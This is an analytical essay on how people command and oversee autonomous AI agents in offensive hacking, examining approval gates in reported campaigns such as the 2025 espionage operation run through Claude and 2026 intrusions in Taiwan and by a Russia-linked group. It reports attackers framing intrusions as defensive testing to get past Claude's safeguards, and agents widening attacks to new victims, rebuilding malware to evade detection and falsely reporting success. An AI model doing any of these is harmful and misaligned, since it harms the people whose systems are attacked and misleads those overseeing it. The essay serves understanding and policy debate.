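# Human Command and Oversight of Autonomous AI Agents in Offensive Cyber Operations

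## What people hand over to AI agents in a cyber operation

An offensive cyber operation is an intrusion into someone else's computer systems without their consent, to steal, disrupt or destroy. Intelligence services, armed forces and criminals all run such operations. Lawyers have no single agreed definition. *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations*, an essay from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at West Point, notes that the US Department of Defense uses two. The strategic definition is about projecting power through cyberspace. The operational and tactical one lists actions against an adversary's systems, such as gaining access to them, disrupting them or destroying them.

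Both definitions describe the same operation at different levels. Someone has to decide that an intrusion is worth attempting, and someone has to carry it out. Carrying it out used to take most of the time. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that human operators could spend hours or days on the steps of an operation, and that slow stages held back whole campaigns. Attackers, and more recently some armed forces, have started to hand this work to AI agents. These are language models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps and choose the steps themselves.

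### The stages of an intrusion

Specialists have two standard ways of breaking down an intrusion. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain is a short sequence of stages, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives". MITRE ATT&CK is a much longer public catalogue of the techniques attackers use. A coarser sequence is enough for most purposes: choosing a target, reconnaissance, breaking in, moving through the network, and taking data or causing damage.

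Suppose an intelligence service wants to obtain the drawings of a new patrol boat from a foreign shipyard. Its strategic decisions determine the operation's purpose, whom it may affect and how much risk the service will take. The rest are tactical decisions about how to carry out each technical step.

Choosing the target is almost all strategy. The service has to decide whether the boat is worth an intrusion into a friendly country, and whether to look in the shipyard or the navy's procurement office. It may also rule out some systems, such as the dockside crane controls, because a mistake there could kill someone. A machine has little to do at this stage beyond compiling a list of the shipyard's internet addresses.

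Reconnaissance starts with the shipyard's name. A person or an agent scans its machines, works out what software each one runs, and collects staff names from public pages. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025), which describes what agents can do for attackers and defenders at each stage of the kill chain, lists all of these as tasks an attacker's agent can do alone. Reconnaissance involves a lot of work, and nearly all of it is tactical. The remaining strategic decisions are mostly about how much risk of detection to accept, since a fast scan saves days but may alert the defenders.

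After reconnaissance, the service breaks into the target's systems. The tactical work is to find a weakness in, say, an old remote-login server, write code that exploits it, and check that the code works. The decision to break in at all is strategic, because discovery from this point on means a dispute between two governments. The decision to use a secret flaw that the service has been saving is also strategic, because defenders who spot it can get it fixed everywhere.

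The login server does not hold the drawings, so the next job is to collect passwords, try them on other machines, find an account with wider rights, and repeat. An agent can make hundreds of these attempts without anyone needing to know about each one. But suppose one of the passwords also works on the systems of an engine supplier in a third country. Trying it there takes a second and is technically no different from the previous attempt, but it brings a new victim and a new government into the operation.

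In the last stage, the service copies the drawings out or, if it wants sabotage, deletes or corrupts them. Finding the right folders and sorting the stolen files are tactical tasks. The strategic decisions are how much to take, whether to keep payroll records copied with the drawings, and whether to destroy anything.

The supplier's password is one reason not to sort decisions by stage alone, and scanning is another. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary network scanner in a power plant, where the equipment is delicate enough that a scan could cause a catastrophe. Reconnaissance is usually the most mechanical stage of an intrusion, but it would be dangerous on that network.

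### Scripts, agents and orchestrators

Attackers automated their work long before language models. Happe and colleagues call the older tools determinate, meaning that a person can list in advance every action a tool can take, its configuration limits where it acts, and two runs give much the same output. Their examples are Nessus, which scans for vulnerabilities, and Metasploit, which delivers exploits from a curated set. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents in attack and defence, makes the same distinction for longer automated pipelines, which run predefined workflows and adapt only when somebody rewrites the rules. At the shipyard, a script might try 500 known flaws on the login server, report that none works, and stop.

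An agent reads that result and tries something else. It consists of a model, the set of learned numbers that produces the reasoning, and a scaffold, the ordinary code around the model that supplies tools, memory and a planning loop. The scaffold typically behaves the same way each time, as Happe and colleagues note, but the model does not, so the same agent may take a different route into the same shipyard on another day. In a 2026 ransomware operation that the security firm Sysdig named JadePuffer, the agent met a failed login, diagnosed the cause and got past it in 31 seconds, according to Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human*.

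Happe and colleagues compare building an offensive AI agent to teaching students a method rather than writing code for one particular break-in. An operator can still withhold tools from the agent or block its access to certain addresses, but cannot read the full list of its steps beforehand. Even the developer may not know everything the tool can do, because someone can swap in a newer model after release and give it abilities the developer never tested.

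Larger operations use several agents and an orchestrator, which is software or another agent that splits a goal into tasks, assigns them to the other agents and collects the results. One agent scans the shipyard, another looks for flaws and a third sorts files, while the orchestrator records their findings and moves the work from one stage to the next. In a real case, attackers broke into government systems in Taiwan in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*, drawing on research by the Israeli firm Dream, describes a platform that ran up to eight agents at once, ranked the possible attack paths and reordered them as circumstances changed. When one technique failed, the platform had another agent search the internet for an alternative.

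Splitting an operation into small tasks makes it harder to oversee. In the 2025 espionage campaign run through Anthropic's AI model Claude, each task looked legitimate on its own, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A human supervisor who reads one task at a time can likewise miss what the tasks add up to. ATT&CK, the standard vocabulary for attack techniques, is not much help either, because it had no entry for the orchestration that set this campaign apart. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors do.

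### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement come from the debate on autonomous weapons. An opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, frames that debate in the standard way, as being about whether a system may select targets and apply force without authorisation. In an intrusion, a person is in the loop when an agent cannot take an action until that person approves it. A person is on the loop when the agent acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. If nobody approves or watches, people are out of the loop. An approval gate is a point where an agent must stop until a person authorises the next stage.

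These labels fit single actions better than whole systems, though writers often apply them to systems. The service might let its agents map the shipyard overnight with nobody watching, which puts people out of the loop. In the morning the orchestrator reports a weak login server and waits for an officer to approve the break-in, which puts the officer in the loop. For the rest of the day the agents try passwords while the officer follows a log and can shut them off, which puts the officer on the loop. The officer has to approve again before the agents send out any drawings. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recommends designing military systems in roughly this way, so that the stakes of each action determine the human's role.

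A single autonomy label for a whole system can mislead. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) grades autonomy from Level 0, where a system only makes recommendations, to Level 3, where it plans and executes a whole task with little or no human intervention. At Level 2, a system does part of the work alone but needs approval at critical points. The survey finds offensive systems heavily concentrated at Level 3 and most defensive ones below it. But many of the offensive agents run in sandboxes, closed test environments where mistakes harm nobody, so the finding is better evidence of what researchers like to build than of how much autonomy a spy service would allow.

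"In the loop" is also used loosely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers as remaining in the loop because they set the targets and reviewed the exfiltration (the removal of stolen data). On the stricter definition, naming a target at the start does not put anyone in the loop for what follows, and a review counts only if the data cannot leave before it. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads US Army Cyber Command, described that command's own agents more plainly in remarks reported by AFCEA, a military communications association. He said they "get set on a mission with a human watching", which places the human on the loop.

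### The mission-commander model

In the mission-commander model, people set the objective and limits and give the key approvals, while agents choose and carry out the technical steps. The officer in the shipyard case says what to get and what to leave alone, then gives approval twice. Many writers have described this division of labour, but they use different terms with different implications.

In 2025, Anthropic described humans in "strategic supervisory roles", and IAPS described people who had "shifted from operators to supervisors". *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems under attack, reports that the model became "the primary operator" while humans set objectives and rough constraints. Happe and colleagues use "human overseer" when discussing safeguards and "human commanders" when discussing agents that lie to the people in charge. *Direct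 Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), on civilians who join in cyber conflict, uses the term "configuration-then-autonomous-execution". In SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, the security executive Kevin Surace called the Taiwan intrusion "near-autonomous" because humans had still selected the targets and defined the objectives.

*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) uses the most military wording. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer who runs agents at home as a hobby, treats them as subordinates under mission command, the military practice of telling people what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. The article uses the phrase "mission commander" only as the title of one of ten human posts in a proposed trial unit.

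"Supervisor" ordinarily means someone who is still watching, whereas a person who configures a system and lets it execute may not be. "Commander" also implies that the person will answer for the result. "Orchestrator" is ambiguous because Anthropic's reports usually use it for the AI, while *BOSSAI*, the security company Acronis' account of a 2026 campaign, describes the campaign as "orchestrated by a lone operator".

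Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the operating model of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The report covers only cases that Anthropic considered most notable, all involving its own models, so it can't be used to estimate how common the practice is among attackers in general.

### Who does the work, who controls it, who answers for it

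Arguments about autonomous hacking often treat these three questions as one. The amount of work is the easiest to measure, but it is a poor indicator of the other two.

iTnews' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, a Reuters story from October 2026, follows a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and got into those of more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By any count of hours this person did almost nothing. But the hacker had set the agents on online shops in four countries and sketched the tactics, and without those few words none of the companies would have had a problem. JadePuffer was similar. A person "set up and pointed the operation", as Sysdig's Michael Clark put it in Financial Express, and supplied the agent with database credentials from an earlier break-in.

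The lone operator in the Acronis case had less control and, after starting the operation, no longer chose the victims. This person built a mesh of 12 agents and told them not to bother their owner. The agents then judged some potentially lucrative targets, including a Honduran military base, to be out of scope and skipped them.

More approvals would not necessarily have helped. Someone who approves every request without the time or knowledge to refuse one has very little control. The Cipher Brief raises this worry about Avengers, a Ukrainian targeting platform that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people are then supposed to validate. In the Modern War Institute article, Oktenli describes a worse case, in which the machine finishes before anyone can intervene and the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". Theorists use the term "meaningful human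 control" for involvement that shapes what a system does and leaves someone answerable for it.

Human control also does not protect the victim, however carefully the person weighs each approval. Happe and colleagues describe human approval as a safety measure, not a security measure, because it helps a well-meaning tester avoid accidents but does not stop a criminal, who will simply approve the attack.

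The sources agree more about who is accountable than about anything else. Happe and colleagues draw on the law of principals and agents to argue that whoever delegates authority to the system stays responsible for its foreseeable actions, so long as the model and tool hid no malicious instructions. Nichols argues that the commander who fielded an agent remains accountable even when tasks pass down a chain of agents, since an agent has no career to lose. Eubank says in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents* that for now "humans are all responsible for risk".

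These claims are about who ought to answer, or who an institution promises will answer. Making someone answer is harder when doing the work, controlling it and answering for it no longer fall to the same person. If an agent tries the engine supplier's password while the officer is asleep at home, the officer has neither done it nor decided on it, but will still be the first person asked about it.

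## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

The case that made this division of labour widely known began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts using its model Claude. In a full report two months later, Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 and said the group had tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims. The Chinese embassy in the United States denied involvement, according to the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*.

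The group worked through Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. The attackers built a framework around it to coordinate separate instances of Claude. These instances used ordinary open-source security tools, which the attackers connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop in *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the framework and that it was the hardest part of the system. Once it existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

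Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December 2025 that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The attackers had spread the work over many accounts and hidden where their traffic came from. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days determining its extent, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected.

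### Six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. People did nearly all the work in the first phase, and the agents did most of it in the other five.

| Phase | What people did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Entered the targets and presented the work to Claude as defensive security testing | Almost nothing |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Gave general direction | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and listed possible weaknesses |
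| 3. Finding and testing weaknesses | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in | Wrote and tested attack code, reported the result, and broke in after approval |
| 4. Credentials and movement | Reviewed stolen credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems | Collected credentials, tried them on other systems and recorded what each one opened |
| 5. Collecting data | Approved what to take | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value |
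| 6. Documentation | Used the records to plan further work and hand it over | Kept records throughout the campaign |

The campaign did not move through the phases in strict order. In one successful intrusion, the agents mapped the victim's internal network and identified its databases. Anthropic counts this as reconnaissance, although the attackers must already have been inside. The framework also kept a separate record for each target, so the agents could be at the data stage with one target while still looking for a way into another.

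The agents' files listed the services they found, the credentials they stole and the methods they used. An operator could resume an attack after a break of several days, or pass it to a colleague, without reconstructing its history by hand. Anthropic also has evidence suggesting that the group gave other teams lasting access to some networks once the first operators had the intelligence they wanted. If so, the person who approved a break-in may not have been the person who later used the access.

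Anthropic contrasts GTG-1002's campaign with a "vibe hacking" operation it had reported a few months earlier. In that operation, an attacker also used Claude inside other people's networks, but people directed the work as it went along. GTG-1002 attacked more targets and intervened much less often.

### Where the approvals stood

People kept four kinds of decision for themselves: choosing the targets, approving the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorising the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and deciding how much data to take and keep. The choice of targets was an order given before the agents started. The other three were approval gates, and how much control they gave people depended on what the agents had done before stopping for approval.

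Anthropic gives an example of the human approval required before exploitation. In the example, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The agents scanned the target, found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it, confirmed that the code worked and produced a report. The operator then reviewed the findings and approved exploitation before the agents used the code to break in.

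By then, however, the agents had already run the code against the target and watched for a response to confirm that it worked. If the operator had refused, the group would have stayed out of the network, but this intrusive test would still have happened and might have left traces for the defenders to find. The gate came after the agents had proved the attack worked and before they made use of it, which is later than "moving from reconnaissance to exploitation" suggests.

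Klein told CyberScoop about an earlier check, in which Claude first returned a list of everything it had found belonging to the target and did not go on to penetration testing "until the human reviews". Both checks may have existed. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person examined Claude's output or sent the model back to do more.

Anthropic's descriptions of how people approved the use of stolen credentials are not quite consistent. In the overview, people authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through the network. In the detailed account of phase four, the authorisation came before the agents collected credentials and tried them across the systems they had discovered. According to the end of that account, people only reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems".

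If a person had to approve each new use, the agent in the shipyard case would have had to wait for the officer before trying the engine supplier's password. If one approval covered the whole phase, the agent would have tried that password along with all the others, and trying a password on a system is using it. The detailed account describes this looser arrangement, and I would give it more weight than a one-line summary.

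It is also unclear how much the operators wanted these gates. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the models still prompted the operators for approval at each of the three points, and he listed this as a limitation of the campaign, along with the models' false reports of success. His account suggests that the operators may have kept approving steps because the system did not work reliably otherwise. An attacker who keeps a gate for that reason will probably drop it when the models improve.

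### What the data approval could still prevent

Anthropic's other worked example covers the extraction of a database. The agents worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. Anthropic lists nine steps for the agents. They log in with stolen credentials, map the database, and extract account details and password hashes (scrambled forms of the passwords). They then identify the accounts with the widest access rights, create a hidden account that lets the attackers return, and download the results to a "local system". Finally, they search the results for intelligence value, sort them and write a summary.

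This time the table shows no break in the agents' work for a person to step in. It places the human review and the approval of "final exfiltration targets" beside the last step, after the agents have created the account and downloaded the data. The table is illustrative, so its layout is weak evidence of the exact sequence, but Anthropic also says in the accompanying text that human review took place only at the final approval stage.

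Whether the person could still stop the data from leaving the victim depends on where the "local system" was. If it was the attackers' own machine, the data had already left. If it was a machine inside the victim's network, the agents had only gathered the data in one place, ready for removal. MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, takes the second view. Its *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes the agents staging the data locally and the attackers reviewing and approving a summary before the data went out through Claude.

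The problem with that reading is that some of the data had almost certainly left the victim's network before anyone approved its removal, even if the main copy had not. Claude runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, so anything it read had to leave the network first, and it had to read at least some of the data to write the summary that the person reviewed. Anthropic also cites the large volume of data going into the model, compared with the text coming out, as evidence that Claude was analysing stolen information.

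On MITRE's reading, a refusal could still have stopped the bulk transfer. That would have spared the victim the larger loss and the attackers the risk of defenders noticing a large outflow of data. If the download had already reached the attackers' machine, the approval was a decision about what to keep and whom to give it to. Anthropic describes the decision as one about "data exfiltration scope and retention", and "retention" makes sense only for data that somebody already holds.

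On either reading, a refusal would not have removed the hidden account or made the password hashes secret again. Anthropic lists no separate approval for creating the account, although this step changed the victim's system and gave the attackers a way back in. An operator's earlier approval to use credentials might have covered it, but only if the operator knew that logging in would lead to the account's creation. The officer in the shipyard case expected to approve any removal of drawings beforehand. Under this arrangement, the officer would have been deciding what to do with drawings that had already been at least partly removed.

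### What the 80 to 90 percent measures

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" in the campaign by itself, and that direct human engagement made up 10 to 20 percent of total effort. The company inferred the split from the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's shorter public summary at first said "thousands of requests per second", an error that the company corrected the next day.

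Several requests per second is good evidence that nobody was approving each action, but it does not show what percentage of the work people did. If Anthropic had counted requests, five approvals among thousands would have put the human share well under 1 percent. Counting time does not produce the published figure either. At the midpoints of the ranges in the two worked examples, people account for about 4 percent of the combined time in the first and 5 percent in the second, and the highest possible share in either is about 14 percent. Anthropic must have counted other human work, perhaps choosing targets or checking results between approvals, but it published no method.

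Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude. Its records would not cover work that people did without the model, which may have included building parts of the framework, trying other tools on the same targets, and spending time deciding which company to attack. The 80 to 90 percent figure is best read as Anthropic's informed judgement about the work it could observe once the framework was running.

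Anthropic and others soon applied the 80 to 90 percent figure to things other than tactical work. Anthropic's summary applied it to "the campaign". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Claude had automated that share of the work that previously required humans, while his written testimony referred to campaign tasks. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, applied the figure to "the operation", and SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) applied it to "the intrusion lifecycle". Just Security kept the original wording about tactical work.

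These versions can't all be right, because choosing the targets is part of a campaign but isn't tactical work. None of them measures decisions, and one person could have made every decision while doing a tenth of the work or less.

Klein and Graham also compared the framework to a team of about ten people under one human operator. By headcount, the AI's share would be ten parts in eleven, or 91 percent. This comparison seems to restate much the same judgement, so it adds little independent support.

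Reports about the campaign often give a second figure, of four to six human decisions. It comes from the summary, where Anthropic wrote "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", and does not appear in the full report. "Campaign" here probably means the attack on a single target, since the full report describes operators as beginning campaigns by entering a target. If so, running all 30 attacks to the end would have required 120 to 180 human decisions. Most of the attacks failed, so the real number was presumably much lower, though still well above six.

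The group's working hours may also indicate how independently the agents worked. Klein told CyberScoop, as evidence that the group was Chinese, that it mostly operated from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that it took lunch breaks. If those hours describe the agents' activity as well as the operators' messages, the agents ran mostly while their operators were at work. That would fit tasks lasting a few hours with someone nearby better than attacks left running unattended overnight.

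Outside descriptions of the campaign's autonomy varied accordingly. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) defined a fully autonomous attack as one that agents execute with minimal human input, and said such attacks were now expected sooner because of the campaign. Klein said that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security, which later questioned Graham, called the campaign "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). The committee's description seems about right to me, because the agents could act freely within each phase while people controlled the start of the attack and at least some of the moves between phases.

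### The dispute over the evidence

Many security specialists criticised the report, most often because they could not check it. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations search their own networks for the same attacker. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender said in the BBC's coverage that Anthropic had made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a specialist who writes as djnn complained that Anthropic had not named the tools, described the stolen information or mapped the techniques to ATT&CK.

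Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham repeated this under oath a month later and said the recipients included other leading AI companies. This reasonably answers the charge that Anthropic withheld information from defenders, but the public still cannot check anything. MITRE has since mapped the campaign to its catalogue, one of the things djnn wanted, but its entries follow Anthropic's account closely and do not independently confirm it.

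Publishing the indicators would not have settled the argument about autonomy. An internet address can help a defender recognise an attacker, but it does not show whether a person or an agent chose the next step. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but asked for more useful evidence. She wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had speeded up compared with standard tools, how the chains of agents worked or how often people had to intervene. Detailed session records could answer much of this, but Anthropic did not publish them.

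Other critics questioned the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. In Graham's testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Anthropic did use the case to argue for government testing of AI models and for limits on selling advanced chips to China. However, Anthropic also disclosed in its report that attackers had got past Claude's safeguards and that the model had made up results, both of which reflect badly on the product. The company's interest is a good reason to want the underlying records, but it does not show that the account is false.

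Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting to stay hidden would more likely build a tool in-house than use a large American company's model, where detection was likely. She concluded that the hackers "did want to be seen". Graham's explanation was that American models were the best available. Neither had direct evidence of what the group was thinking.

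Commentators also disagreed about the significance of the campaign's off-the-shelf tools. Beaumont noted that defenders could already detect the techniques in the report. Lawfare answered that one would expect open-source tools. Lawfare's argument is the better one on the question of command. The campaign was new because agents chose which tool to run and what to do with the result, and they can do that with a familiar scanner as well as with a secret one. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, similarly called the attacks themselves trivial and said that the frightening part was how far the AI drove the orchestration.

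Two academics in the same article doubted the percentage. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the story was probably overstated, since state-backed groups have used automation for years. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called the operation "a hybrid model", in which the AI did the mapping, scanning and credential collection while people supervised the critical decisions. Anthropic's own description is very close to hers, so part of this disagreement is only about wording.

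Mitrokotsa's more serious objection was that linking complex phases of an attack is hard without people validating the results, and that people reportedly had to correct Claude's errors by hand. If operators spent long hours on corrections that Anthropic could not see, the human share of the work was higher than 10 to 20 percent. Nothing in the public record rules that out for September 2025. By the time of the Taiwan intrusion in July 2026, however, the objection was much less convincing as a claim about what agents can do.

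## Operations of 2026 with fewer human decisions

Three operations made public in 2026 seem to have involved fewer human decisions than GTG-1002's campaign, or at least fewer documented ones. Dream reported one, the July intrusion into Taiwanese government systems. Anthropic reported another, by a Russia-linked group it calls GTG-20006. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a third, by a lone hacker whose agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek.

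| | Taiwan | GTG-20006 | DeepSeek case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets | People chose the first ones; it is unclear who added the rest | People | A person set the task; the agent picked the software to attack and the servers to try |
| Known approvals | None | People reviewed what the agents took | None after the first task |
| What the agents decided | Which systems to map, which techniques to use, what to try after a failure | How to rebuild detected malware, how to run routine phishing work | Which product to attack next and when to give up |
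| Result | 85 accounts, more than 2,500 personnel records | Mail from at least eight organisations, drone software, 300,000 identity records | No break-ins by the agent |
| Evidence | The attackers' files, which Dream declined to share, and a short government statement | Anthropic's records, with some outside support | Session logs that the agent exposed by accident |

### The Taiwan campaign

Dream found the operation in an online archive of 1,395 files, which it described as the agents' complete workspace. It published its findings on 12 August 2026 without naming the targeted government. According to HotNews.ro's *Agenți AI au atacat agenția de siguranță nucleară a Taiwanului*, the Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan, and a source told The Register the same.

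The files describe 12 waves of attack between 1 and 4 July, with up to eight agents working at once. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, a summary of the case by the security company Tenable, explains that the agents started from a single government portal. They used information the portal exposed about its login system to find 21 connected systems. HotNews.ro reports that one system publicly listed thousands of employees. The agents guessed passwords based on staff ID numbers, got into 85 accounts and took the personnel records.

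Dream singled out one choice as fully autonomous. The agents followed a link in the portal's code to a guide for developers, downloaded two sample programs and searched them for flaws. Nothing they found led to a break-in. It would have mattered little if a supervisor had missed this decision, because it used some computing time and affected nobody.

The decision to widen the operation was much more serious. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream saying "the attacker didn't stop at primary targets". The operation went on to scan government IT suppliers, a government email system, the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Each was a new victim, like the engine supplier in the shipyard case, and some may run equipment that a careless scan could disturb.

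"The attacker" could mean a person or the software. Tenable says the agents chose when to expand into new sectors. Cris Thomas of the code-security company Semgrep stressed the human role, telling Reuters that somebody had to choose whom to attack and set an objective (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). Both accounts can be true if people named the first target and the agents found the others. The operators' instructions might show whether anyone had authorised targeting the nuclear agency in advance, but Dream declined to share its data with Reuters.

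Some coverage also made the later stage sound more successful than it was. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that the campaign "hit" the nuclear safety agency. Reuters and Dream itself describe only scanning there, with no theft.

Neither CyberScoop nor Tenable mentions an approval gate, and Dream reported that the system could adapt during an operation without human intervention. However, the twelve waves took place over four days, an average of three a day, so a person could have started each wave or read its results before the next. This is only a guess based on the tempo, but Taiwan's own account does not rule it out.

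Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs responded the day after Dream's report, describing a hybrid approach and naming OpenClaw, one of the two open-source agent frameworks that Dream had found in the archive. Blanchard and Satter report the ministry as saying that the hackers combined "manual operations" with agent-assisted attacks. CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) has "conventional operations" instead. "Manual" implies that people were working directly on the intrusion as it happened, whereas "conventional" might only mean older automated tools. Neither wording fits the "fully autonomous attack" in CNN's opening sentence.

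The dates also seem to conflict. Dream's waves ended on 4 July, but HSToday's *Taiwan Government Says It Was Hit by ‘Abnormal’ AI-Assisted Cyberattack* says that the attack began on 20 July. Blanchard and Satter instead date to 20 July the warnings that Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security issued during its investigation, and Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) gives the same sequence. If they are right, the first warning went out 16 days after the last wave, and HSToday probably mistook the date of the warnings for the date of the attack. The ministry may have been describing a different or longer intrusion, but the shared month, target and software make that less likely.

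The ministry's statement therefore supports the claim that agents took part in an attack on the government in July. It gives much less support to Dream's figures. CNN attributes the counts of 21 systems and 85 accounts to Dream alone, although Tenable writes as though the ministry had confirmed them.

Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck made the most specific criticisms, in comments to TechRadar. Dream published no indicators of compromise and no confirmation from the victim, and it did not identify the model behind the agents. Dream claimed in its summary that the attackers had installed backdoors, but reported in its detailed account that a login requirement blocked the attempt. TechRadar mistakenly described the eight agents as eight AI models, which makes it easy to overlook that Dream did not identify the underlying model.

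Even so, Dream had files from the attackers' side, including stolen data, and Anthropic had no such files in 2025. Agents presumably wrote many of the notes in the archive, and Claude's false reports of success in the GTG-1002 campaign are a good reason to distrust an agent's notes about itself. Stolen personnel records are harder to dismiss, so the evidence for the theft is stronger than the evidence for the backdoors. The evidence is weakest for claims about how often a person stepped in.

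The identity of those people is uncertain too. The operators wrote to each other in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Tenable thinks a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker is slightly more likely to be responsible than the state itself, and notes that Dream is the only source of technical evidence. Nobody outside the operation can say whether a government chose the targets or only benefited from the attacks.

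### GTG-20006 and control by written procedure

Anthropic ties GTG-20006 to the espionage group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. The group targeted Ukrainian officials and soldiers, European governments and makers of military drones. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the targets.

People seem to have spent little time on individual steps in the group's routine work. Agents researched and registered internet domains, set up servers for phishing emails, sent the emails and watched for victims. According to Anthropic, the human stepped in mainly to revise "skills", the reusable instructions that told Claude Code how to run each workflow.

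Someone who works this way has real power over the operation but sees few of its individual actions. Changing one instruction affects every email the agents send afterwards. None of the three standard labels fits well, because the person keeps changing how the agents write the emails but does not approve each one and may not watch them go out.

The group also automated its response to discovery. Agents checked whether security products had flagged its malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. They then placed the new version on a server, ready for use. Anthropic does not say whether a person decided when to use it. An intelligence service would normally pause and reconsider after being discovered. The officer in the shipyard case, for example, might withdraw for a month or give up on the drawings if the defenders found the service's tools. GTG-20006 had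 decided in advance to repair the tool and carry on.

People may have supervised the intrusions themselves more closely. Anthropic writes that Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved through networks "under the actor's direction". That sounds more hands-on than GTG-1002's campaign, in which agents worked for hours between approvals. Anthropic gives no timings for GTG-20006 and doesn't estimate how much of the work humans did, so ranking the two groups by autonomy would be guesswork. The GTG-20006 case does show that people can hand over much of the work around an intrusion, from phishing to maintaining malware.

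It also yielded far more than anything Anthropic confirmed in 2025. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also stole from a North African government authority, taking more than 300,000 identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

To reach some of its targets, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. The attackers' servers received traffic and device details from guests who connected through these companies, although the group was mainly interested in people connected with Ukraine. Including ordinary travellers was a strategic decision about whom the operation could affect. An agent could have carried out that decision without treating those guests any differently from the intended targets.

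The evidence that these attacks happened is stronger than for GTG-1002, because Anthropic included indicators of compromise this time and Microsoft had published its own report on the hotel technique in July. Claims about the division of labour still rest on Anthropic's reading of its own records.

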